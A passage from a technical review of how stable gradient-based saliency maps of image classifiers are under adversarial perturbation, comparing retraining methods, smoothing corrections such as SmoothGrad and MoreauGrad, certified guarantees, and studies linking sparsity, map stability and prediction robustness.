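Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette with each method, stopping at a similar training loss, and attacked the maps of 500 images. They repeated the experiment with smaller networks on STL-10 and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. They measured sensitivity as the distance between normalised maps. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

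| Training | Accuracy, Imagenette | Sensitivity, Imagenette | Sensitivity, STL-10 | Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ℓ2 gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
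| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The gradient penalty adds the squared ℓ2 norm of the log-probability's gradient to the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation is similar to adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the image.

On Imagenette, the larger learning rate worked as well as the gradient penalty and used about a quarter of the compute. It also raised accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that the baseline's learning rate was too low. The other methods used the same low rate because several of them failed to train at higher ones. A badly tuned learning rate could therefore account for some of the instability that earlier studies attributed to ReLU networks in general.

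The gradient penalty matters most for the question of whether sparsity helps. Unlike adversarial training in its usual ℓ∞ form, an ℓ2 penalty does not favour sparse gradients. Yet the ResNet-50's maps were about half as sensitive with the penalty as with adversarial training. If sparsity were what made maps stable, we would expect adversarial training to produce the less sensitive maps. This evidence is indirect, since Mehrpanah and colleagues did not report how sparse the gradient maps were.

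The ranking also depends on the dataset. On STL-10 the two methods were about equal. On CIFAR-10 the gradient penalty made maps less stable than standard training did, while adversarial training halved their sensitivity. Even on Imagenette, adversarial training did better for integrated gradients, with a sensitivity of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for the penalty. Adversarial training on Imagenette used a perturbation budget of only 0.0001, with pixel values scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so each colour value could change by less than a hundredth of a step on the 0–255 scale. A normal budget might have given a different result.

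Training with softplus, the method that most directly removes the kinks, gave the most consistent results, with sensitivities between 0.08 and 0.15 on all three datasets. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 2 points below the baseline, a difference smaller than the reported spread. But less curvature in the activation function did not always help. When Mehrpanah and colleagues varied β, stability got worse at β = 7, and they had no explanation.

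The distances varied widely between images. The standard deviation was 0.54 for standard training and more than 0.2 for the larger learning rate, where it was over twice the mean. Since distances cannot be negative, this wide a spread means that some maps still changed a lot under attack, even though most barely changed.

The attack may also have been too weak to find the worst cases. Under random noise, the average sensitivity was 0.15 for both the gradient penalty and the larger learning rate, which is higher than under attack. Either the noise was larger than the attack's perturbations, or the ten-step search missed perturbations that would have done more damage. The methods also differed less under noise, where standard training scored 0.23 and adversarial training 0.19.

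All of these networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet and pretrained models to future work. Someone who already has a trained network cannot change the learning rate it was trained with, and replacing its ReLUs with softplus is risky. With β = 1, that replacement reduced the ResNet-50 to chance accuracy on ten classes, probably because softplus adds an offset in every layer. If the ReLU network were kept for predictions and the softplus copy used only for maps, the maps would explain a network that cannot classify the images.

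## The case for correcting the map after training

Someone who receives a finished network cannot retrain it, but can still compute a steadier or sparser saliency map from it. An early result also suggested that training a network to resist attacks on its predictions would not protect its maps. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi attacked the vanilla gradient maps of two small MNIST networks and measured what share of the top 25% of pixels stayed in the top 25%. The share was 57.3% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one.

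### Averaging over noisy copies

The simplest correction is SmoothGrad. If its noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the map is

$$\phi_{\text{SG}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \big[ \nabla f(x + z) \big]$$

This map cannot jump, even in a ReLU network. Two images a short distance $d$ apart have almost the same cloud of noisy copies around them, and the clouds differ in a share of at most about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. Only that share can change the average. If no gradient is longer than $M$, swapping one gradient for another changes it by at most $2M$, so

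$$\|\phi_{\text{SG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{SG}}(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \, \frac{M}{\sigma} \, \|x' - x\|_2 \;\approx\; 0.8 \, \frac{M}{\sigma} \, \|x' - x\|_2$$

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, published a limit of this form, which does not depend on the number of pixels. Their constant of 0.5 is too small and should be 0.8. In the two-pixel classifier $\max(2x_1, 2x_2)$ with σ = 0.1, moving from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) changes the SmoothGrad map from (1.06, 0.94) to (0.94, 1.06). The change has length 0.159, which is above their limit of 0.141 but below the corrected limit of 0.226.

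The vanilla gradient flips from (2, 0) to (0, 2) for the same perturbation, so averaging helps a great deal here. Averaging also spreads the scores almost evenly over the two pixels, which makes the map more stable but less sparse. The limit covers only the absolute change. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel in the average and shrink the map, which can still change a lot once software normalises it.

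The limit applies to the exact average, which no one can compute. On company accounts and shopping records with at most 15 features, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues found that about 200 copies were enough to make the map nearly constant under random perturbations. They did not test adversarial attacks or image data.

### Whose gradient is it?

One objection to SmoothGrad is that its map describes the wrong function. The map is the exact gradient of $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+z)]$, the network's average output over the noise, rather than of the deployed network $f$. At (0.51, 0.50), small changes to the second pixel do not affect the deployed classifier's output, yet the SmoothGrad map gives that pixel 47% of the importance. In a colour image 224 pixels square, noise with σ = 0.15 on the 0–1 scale has a typical ℓ2 length of 58, so the gradients are computed at noisy copies that are far from the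 original image.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, describe a trade-off between staying close to the vanilla gradient and producing stable maps. They prove that the distance between the smoothed map and the vanilla gradient is at most proportional to σ, and in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the distance grew steadily with σ. Smoothing also made the maps of networks trained on different data more similar. For two ResNet-50s trained on separate sets of 500,000 photographs, the overlap of the top 500 pixels (intersection divided by union) rose from 6% to 12%. Ye and Farnia distinguish this stability under retraining from stability under attack. They recommend staying close to the vanilla gradient when debugging a misclassification, and smoothing more when using maps to learn about the data.

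A good reply to the objection is that the SmoothGrad map does describe the deployed network, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues also proved that its scores are the slopes of the linear function that best fits the network's outputs on the noisy copies. Whether this makes the map less faithful depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) points out that, in certain settings, many measures of faithfulness reduce to how closely a map matches the gradient, and no map can score better on those than the vanilla gradient.

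Smoothing does better on tests that do not use the gradient as the standard. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) uses a test that arranges images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the right image. Across 5,000 ImageNet examples, integrated gradients scored 0.402 without smoothing and 0.411 with Gaussian smoothing.

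Deploying $F$ itself would also remove the mismatch, but it would change the predictions and require far more computation for each one, which defeats the purpose of leaving the model unchanged.

### Thresholding first, then averaging

Levine and colleagues wanted a sparser map with a guarantee about which pixels stay on top. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, has three steps:

1. Make $q$ copies of the image with Gaussian noise.
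2. Compute the vanilla gradient of each copy, give the top share τ of the values a score of 1, and give the rest 0.
3. Average these maps of ones and zeros.

A pixel's score $s$ is then the fraction of copies in which it ranked in the top τ. Because the averaging comes after the thresholding, it smooths out the jumps in score that thresholding a finished map creates at the cutoff.

The guarantee holds because averaging any score between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise limits how much a perturbation can change it. If $s$ is the averaged score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, a perturbation of ℓ2 length $r$ can change $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ by at most $r/\sigma$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r = \sigma/4$, a pixel that scores 0.90 can fall to about 0.85 at worst, and one that scores 0.50 can rise to about 0.60 at most, so the first pixel stays ahead of the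 second.

Applied to a whole ranking, this gives a lower bound on top-k intersection. If $s_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest score, at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels stay in the top $k$ whenever

$$\Phi\!\left( \Phi^{-1}\big(s_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2r}{\sigma} \right) \ge s_{[2k-i]}$$

Suppose six pixels have the scores (0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05), with $k = 3$ and $r = \sigma/4$. For $i = 2$, the left side is 0.78 and the right side is the fourth score, 0.50. The fourth, fifth and sixth pixels therefore cannot overtake the first two. At most two pixels can be ahead of either one, so both stay in the top three. The third pixel has no such guarantee, because its score can fall to 0.50 while the fourth rises to 0.60.

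In practice the scores are estimates, so the bound has to allow for sampling error. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, the allowance for a 224 × 224 colour image is 0.395 on each side. Two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79, which makes the bound useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which lowers the allowance to 0.031 but requires 8,192 backward passes per map.

Ordinary SmoothGrad, scaled to the range from 0 to 1, had no useful stability guarantee on ImageNet, probably because most of its scores lie too close together. Sparsified SmoothGrad spreads the scores out by thresholding them, and it did get meaningful bounds for the top 20% of values under perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.03. This is one clear case in which sparsity helps stability, though the improvement is in how much stability can be proved.

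A slightly relaxed version of the method was much more stable than SmoothGrad under an actual attack on a CIFAR-10 network, but only about as stable as a variant that averages squared gradients. That variant had almost no certified overlap on ImageNet (0.02% at best), so a map without a certificate is not necessarily fragile. A stronger attack might do more damage, because this one took its gradients from a separately trained softplus network and used 512 noisy copies, while the defence used up to 8,192.

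### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, replace random averaging with an optimisation problem. The Moreau envelope of a function $f$ is

$$f^\rho(x) = \min_{\tilde{x}} \; f(\tilde{x}) + \frac{1}{2\rho} \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2$$

From the image $x$, one looks for a nearby image $\tilde{x}$ with a lower class score, and pays for the squared distance moved. A larger ρ makes moving cheaper. The MoreauGrad map is the gradient of the envelope, which is the move itself, divided by ρ:

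$$m(x) = \nabla f^\rho(x) = \frac{x - \tilde{x}}{\rho}$$

Where $f$ is differentiable, this equals the vanilla gradient at $\tilde{x}$. In the two-pixel classifier with ρ = 0.05, the best move from (0.51, 0.50) is to (0.455, 0.455), which lies on the kink. Pixel one moves by 0.055 and pixel two by 0.045, and dividing by ρ gives the map (1.10, 0.90). The map for the perturbed image is (0.90, 1.10).

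If $f$ is convex, a short argument shows why the map changes slowly. Take a second image $y$ with minimiser $\tilde{y}$. Since $x = \tilde{x} + \rho\, m(x)$,

$$\|x - y\|^2 = \|\tilde{x} - \tilde{y}\|^2 + 2\rho \, (\tilde{x} - \tilde{y}) \cdot \big(m(x) - m(y)\big) + \rho^2 \|m(x) - m(y)\|^2$$

The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the middle term cannot be negative. Dropping the first two terms leaves $\|m(x) - m(y)\| \le \|x - y\| / \rho$.

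Neural networks are not convex, so Zhang and Farnia extend the result to functions that become convex after adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x\|^2$, provided that ρ is less than 1/λ. The limit is then $1/\min(\rho,\, 1/\lambda - \rho)$. A ReLU unit with a negative output weight has a downward kink that no λ can make convex, so for such networks they first average $f$ over Gaussian noise, which ensures that the condition holds with λ = $M/\sigma$. With the best choice of ρ, the limit becomes $2M/\sigma$. This is about 2.5 times the limit for SmoothGrad alone, so the envelope does not improve the guarantee for a ReLU network.

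It adds a clean way to make the map sparse, which is to include in the minimisation a penalty $\eta \|\tilde{x} - x\|_1$, proportional to the total distance the pixels move. As in sparse coding, this sets scores smaller than η in magnitude to zero and moves the others towards zero by η. The operation never widens the gap between two values, so the limit on the map's change still holds. A group penalty does the same for patches, setting a whole patch to zero unless the length of its gradient exceeds η.

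The limit still holds, but the displayed map may change. The table shows the scores for the two-pixel classifier with ρ = 0.05, without their signs.

| η | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) | Gini index | Length of change | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.10, 0.90) | (0.90, 1.10) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 1 | (0.20, 0) | (0, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 |

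The change in the map has the same length in every row, equal to the theoretical limit. But the penalty shrinks the map, so the change becomes larger relative to it, and at η = 1 all the importance moves from one pixel to the other.

Zhang and Farnia tested their method, MoreauGrad, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet, using the ℓ2 attack of Levine and colleagues. Its maps were more stable than those of SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, as measured by top-k intersection, SSIM (which gives sparse maps inflated scores) and the distance between normalised maps, which would have revealed the problem in the table. MoreauGrad's maps were about as far from the vanilla gradient as SmoothGrad's, so greater distance from that gradient does not explain their extra stability.

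### Correcting the map or retraining the network

These comparisons all used normally trained networks. Against the attack by Gong and colleagues, retraining protected the maps much better than smoothing-based corrections such as Sparsified SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad.

Wang and Kong report a similar comparison. They smooth the map with noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball, here with a radius of 0.5, and attack the smoothed map directly. The table shows top-k intersection on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and IGR is their earlier training method, which keeps the direction of the map steady.

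| Training | Vanilla gradient | Smoothed | Integrated gradients | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34% | 39% | 47% | 53% |
| TRADES | 65% | 61% | 68% | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | 66% | 63% | 71% | 67% |
| IGR | 84% | 84% | 84% | 85% |

Smoothing made the ordinary network's maps 4 to 6 points more stable, whereas retraining gained 20 to 50 points. On two of the three retrained networks, smoothing made the maps slightly less stable. Correcting the map after training is therefore a fallback for people who cannot retrain, at least with this amount of noise.

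### Later guarantees

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a tool from privacy research that limits how much a random output can depend on its input. Their top-k guarantee covers any ℓp norm with $p \ge 1$, including the ℓ∞ norm that most attacks use. In experiments, they report about 10% better stability than earlier methods, and twice the stability when computation is very limited.

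Wang and Kong aimed to guarantee a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed maps before and after a perturbation. If $h$ is the smoothed map and $A$ is the most it can change, their bound is

$$T = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + A^2}}$$

The formula gives the cosine when the change is perpendicular to the map. A change of the same length can turn the map further if it also shortens the map. With $\|h\| = 1$ and $A = 0.6$, the formula gives 0.86, but the cosine can fall to 0.80. Once $A$ exceeds $\|h\|$, which happens when $T$ is below 0.71, the limit on the change does not rule out a complete reversal. Every bound they report is below 0.71, ranging from 0.17 to 0.64.

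A further problem on ImageNet is that, in 150,528 dimensions, the noise balls around the original and perturbed images barely overlap at any of the radii tested. $A$ is therefore twice the largest possible length of a map, as it would be for any two images. On MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images in each setting broke the bound, but this is experimental evidence and not a certificate.

The most detailed guarantee so far is for single pixels. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) threshold the saliency maps of 100 noisy copies of the image (σ = 0.15). They certify a pixel as important if its probability of being in the top $K$% is above 75%, certify it as unimportant if its probability of being outside the top $K$% is above 75%, and otherwise abstain. With 99.9% confidence, the certified labels hold for every perturbation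 with an ℓ2 norm below 0.10.

They applied the certificate to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. On a ResNet-18, it certified almost no pixels for vanilla gradient and integrated gradients, which produce the kind of map that most attacks and defences concern. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Coarser maps from the last convolutional layer had more certified pixels, but a high share can be misleading. Vanilla gradients at that layer formed an almost constant grid, which was very stable but located the right object no better than chance.

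### Certified budgets and attack budgets

Certificates and attacks usually measure perturbations in different norms. For a 224×224 colour image, changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget gives the ℓ2 lengths in the table.

| Perturbation | Largest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Certified by Levine and colleagues | 0.03 |
| Certified by Anani and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Attack with a budget of 1/255 | 1.5 |
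| Attack with a budget of 2/255 | 3.0 |
| Attack with a budget of 8/255 | 12.2 |

Changing a single colour value by 8 steps on the 0–255 scale uses the whole budget of 0.03. The attack on the trailer truck photograph could use a perturbation about 400 times as long.

More noise does not close the gap. Anani and colleagues certify a radius of $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or 0.67σ, so covering a perturbation of length 12.2 would take noise with a standard deviation of 18, when pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The corrected maps may well resist larger perturbations than the certificates cover, but only attacks can test that.

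### The price of sparsifying a map

Gong and colleagues began their argument for retraining with a single example, in which sparsifying a vanilla gradient map raised its Gini index but lowered its fidelity score by more than 82%. The score is the average drop in the output as one deletes the highest-scoring pixels, divided by the average drop for the vanilla gradient. The vanilla gradient therefore always scores 100%, and so does any method that, like theirs, changes the network and then displays the changed network's vanilla gradient.

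The example shows that sparsifying made that one map less faithful, since removing pixels in the sparsified order lowered the output less than a fifth as much. It cannot show that a retrained network has more faithful maps than an ordinary one, because each network's maps would be tested against that network's own output. The DiffROAR scores are better evidence for that.

Corrected maps can also do well in deletion tests. When Anani and colleagues removed the pixels they had certified as important, a ResNet-18's confidence fell fastest for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation. But deleting the uninformative grids from the last layer also caused a steep fall, which the researchers attribute to artefacts left in the image by the deleted grid pattern.

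## Whether sparse maps, stable maps and robust predictions go together

Each remedy rests partly on the assumption that one good property leads to another. Advocates of sparsity expect sparser maps to change less under perturbation, and advocates of adversarial training expect networks with robust predictions to have stable maps too. Other researchers expect networks with small or clean gradients to resist attacks on their predictions. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, but some of the experiments don't measure what their conclusions require.

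### Do sparser maps change less?

The most direct test is the March 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues. For each of three datasets, they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra smoothing block. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, and kept all other training settings the same within each dataset.

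The smoothing block comes after the first convolutional or residual block, where the network's activations form a stack of feature maps $A$. It blurs each feature map with a filter three pixels wide, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The idea is that abrupt differences between neighbouring activations make the input gradient change abruptly too, so blurring the activations should stabilise the saliency map without making it less sparse.

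The table shows results for vanilla gradient. ROS is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, and lower is better. For the ROAD faithfulness score, higher is better.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
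| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
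| Imagenette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and raised (worsened) their ROS on all three datasets. Integrated gradients showed the same pattern, with the Gini index rising by 0.03 to 0.10. On Imagenette, both these effects and the gain in prediction robustness were small. The training attack there used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 1/255, so every step pushed colour values to the edge of their permitted range and the search could not try values in between.

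Bhusal and colleagues also added Gaussian noise that left the predicted class unchanged and compared the maps using SSIM. Adversarial training raised the similarity on every dataset, and smoothing raised it further, most clearly on Imagenette. SSIM gives sparse maps higher scores, which may partly explain the gain from adversarial training. Sparsity is unlikely to explain the extra gain from smoothing on Imagenette, since the Gini index rose by only 0.01.

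### A trade-off or a denominator?

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training involves a trade-off, making maps sparser but worsening ROS. But ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so it also rises when the logits are steadier, and the paper does not report the two changes separately. On CIFAR-10, ROS rose by 9%. If the adversarially trained network's logits moved half as far as the ordinary network's, the relative change in its maps was about 45% smaller.

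If logit movement fell by more than about 9%, the maps became more stable. This threshold is rough because ROS takes the largest ratio for each image before averaging. But adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%, so the logits probably moved much less. The rise in ROS is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training made maps less stable.

The smoothing results are also uncertain. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of the rise in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on Imagenette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, placing the smoothing block after the second or third residual block left ROS slightly higher than adversarial training alone did. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed network an ROS of 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The ordinary network scored 4.25, so smoothing fully reversed the rise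 only if the 4.16 figure is correct.

An experiment with other filters gives some idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The formula that Bhusal and colleagues print gives the Gaussian filter a standard deviation of about 5 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. In a filter three pixels wide, the weights then differ by less than 5%, so it is almost identical to a plain averaging filter. Yet on Imagenette, the vanilla gradient ROS was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the averaging filter. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 8.56 and 10.18. Both gaps are larger than the improvements credited to Gaussian smoothing in those cases. The most likely cause is ordinary variation between training runs, for which the tables give no estimate.

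The same experiment includes a counterexample to the trade-off. The Imagenette network with a median filter had the sparsest vanilla gradient maps (a Gini index of 0.58), and its ROS was 2.55, lower than the ordinary network's 2.74.

The maps mostly remained faithful. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the ROAD score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette. On Fashion-MNIST, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31, and to 0.28 with smoothing. Bhusal and colleagues report no scores for removing random pixels, so the gains may not all come from better maps.

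In a separate study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated vanilla gradient maps on a scale from 1 to 5, for ten images from each of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not know which network had produced each map.

| Training | Sufficient to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
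| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants clearly preferred the maps of adversarially trained networks, and some described the ordinary ones as too noisy. Smoothing improved sufficiency but barely affected trust. Participants judged each map by itself and never saw how it changed after a perturbation, so the ratings do not measure stability. They also do not show that the trust was justified.

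None of the main tests used an attribution attack, so the study cannot show whether sparser maps resist one. Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison did use one, and the training that favours sparsity did not consistently produce more stable maps.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that sparsity and stability come from different sources. In the two-layer ReLU network that Lunk and colleagues analyse, the map is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the active units. A perturbation can change it only by switching units on or off, which gives

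$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sum_i |a_i| \, \|w_i\|_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \big(a_i^2 + \|w_i\|_2^2\big)$$

The right-hand side is the weight decay penalty in their objective, so weight decay limits how far the map can move, while penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient makes the map sparse. Weight decay also favours the stable classifier $2x_1$, which needs a penalty of only 2, over $\max(2x_1, 2x_2)$, which needs at least 2.83. This fits earlier findings that weight decay steadied maps under random perturbations but barely changed their sparsity. In a wide network, the limit on the map's movement may be too loose to matter.

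A decisive experiment would vary sparsity and input curvature separately. Researchers could train one group of networks against ℓ∞ attacks, which makes maps sparser, and another against ℓ2 attacks, which does not. They could add a curvature penalty to half of each group and match the groups for accuracy and curvature. Applying the same attribution attack to several training runs of each kind would show whether sparser maps change less at equal curvature. Reporting changes in the map and in the logits separately would settle the question about ROS.

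### Do robust predictions bring stable maps?

Many researchers have assumed that networks with robust predictions also have stable maps. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute this. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who devised the penalty on integrated gradients.)

They measured stability with a targeted attack like that of Dombrowski and colleagues, which perturbs one image, the victim, to push its map towards that of another, the target. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ budget, and the score is the squared ℓ2 distance left between the two maps after the attack. They count an explanation as robust if this distance is large. Because testing every pair of images in a dataset would take too long, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters by their ResNet-18 features, took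 15 from each cluster, and attacked all 22,350 ordered pairs of the resulting 150 images.

Chen and colleagues varied prediction robustness using TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. The weight α sets the strength of this penalty, and α = 0 is ordinary training. The table gives some of their results, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The last column is the share of the original distance that the attack removed, calculated from the other two.

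| α | Accuracy under prediction attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

The distance rises with α both before and after the attack, so the rise in the final distance supports the common assumption less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack reduces the distance by a larger absolute amount in the more robust networks. When the reduction is measured as a share of the starting distance, even weak TRADES training helps slightly, and stronger training does not help further.

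Chen and colleagues then looked at the explanation-loss landscape, which is how the distance to the target map varies as the victim image changes. Networks with robust predictions tend to have a flat classification-loss landscape. If explanations worked the same way, networks with larger final distances should have a flatter explanation-loss landscape. They added random noise of increasing strength to the victim image and plotted the distance, and the curves looked equally flat for all values of α. Random noise can easily miss the few directions in which a map changes fastest, so the networks could still differ in ways an attacker could exploit.

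### Training the two properties apart

The second part of the study tried to change map stability without affecting prediction robustness. The method, SEP, adds a term to adversarial training:

$$L(x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda \, \|\phi(x + \zeta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

Here ζ is random Gaussian noise. A positive λ penalises changes in the map and flattens the explanation-loss landscape, while a negative λ rewards changes and sharpens it. The main experiments used maps of the gradient multiplied by the input. The table gives results for ResNet-18. As before, distances are in units of 10⁻⁷ and the last column is calculated.

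| Data | Training | Accuracy | Under prediction attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 81.3% | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, flattened | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, sharpened | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |
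| TinyImageNet | Standard | 28.3% | 0.0% | 1.13 | 0.53 | 53% |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial | 26.3% | 10.8% | 3.12 | 2.35 | 25% |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial, flattened | 26.0% | 10.8% | 1.97 | 1.44 | 27% |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial, sharpened | 26.1% | 10.7% | 4.41 | 3.02 | 32% |

The three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were almost equally accurate under prediction attacks, but the final distance between maps ranged from 8 to 36. Chen and colleagues found similar results with other networks and attribution methods, and conclude that prediction robustness and explanation robustness have no inherent relationship. They confirmed by analysing the Hessian that a positive λ flattened the explanation-loss landscape and a negative λ sharpened it, so by their measure flattening made explanations less robust.

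That result depends on how they measure robustness. They use the final distance from the attacked map to the target, not to the original map, and sparse maps tend to be far apart before any attack. Suppose two maps each sum to 1, spread equally over $m$ pixels, with no pixels in common. The squared distance between them is $2/m$, so halving $m$ doubles it, even if neither map is harder to change. If the maps are not normalised, larger scores also increase the distance.

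The example maps fit this explanation, since sharpened networks highlighted the fewest pixels and flattened networks the most. Chen and colleagues also attribute the greater robustness to the larger starting distance. However, the paper is inconsistent about the effect of flattening, which the results section describes as reducing explanation robustness and the conclusion describes as improving it.

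Adversarial training did make maps harder to manipulate when measured by the share of the distance to the target map that the attack removed. In the ResNet-18, it cut that share from 56% to 32% on CIFAR-10 and from 53% to 25% on TinyImageNet. Flattening left the share almost unchanged, and sharpening made the attack more effective. On full ImageNet, adversarial training cut the share only from 45% to 42%. This measure is imperfect because it too tracks progress towards a target rather than distance from the original map.

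One of the prediction attacks also failed. On Fashion-MNIST, a small adversarially trained network classified 74.0% of the images correctly under attack but only 62.9% without one. An effective attack cannot raise accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always an option. The Fashion-MNIST results for that network are therefore not a reliable measure of its prediction robustness.

Even so, other experiments support a weaker version of the conclusion. Bhusal and colleagues' smoothing block raised the SSIM of CIFAR-10 maps under noise while accuracy under attack stayed near 54%. In a clearer case from Wang and Kong, TRADES made vanilla gradient maps much more stable under an attribution attack than standard training did, and their own training method made them more stable still. Robust training can therefore make maps considerably more stable, but it leaves a lot of room for improvement,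 and it did not help in Levine and colleagues' small MNIST networks.

There seems to be no direct reply to the 2024 study. Chalasani and colleagues' theorem does not serve as one, because its stability term concerns the loss, not the difference between two maps.

To settle the matter, researchers could repeat the TRADES experiment with an attack that turns the map as far as possible from its original direction. They would need several training runs for each value of α, and a prediction attack strong enough to give credible accuracy figures. A second set of networks, with equal accuracy under the prediction attack but different curvature penalties, would show how much map stability can vary when prediction robustness is fixed.

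### Do small gradients make predictions robust?

The third assumption is that if robust networks have small, clean gradients, then training a network to have such gradients may make its predictions robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with the penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, which Drucker and LeCun had introduced in 1992. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in different typefaces, and attacked them with single-step perturbations. The penalty worked well against transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation using one network and applies it to another. For large perturbations, it generally did better than adversarial training. Combining the two methods gave the best results on house numbers. But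 the networks seemed vulnerable when the attacker used the networks' own gradients.

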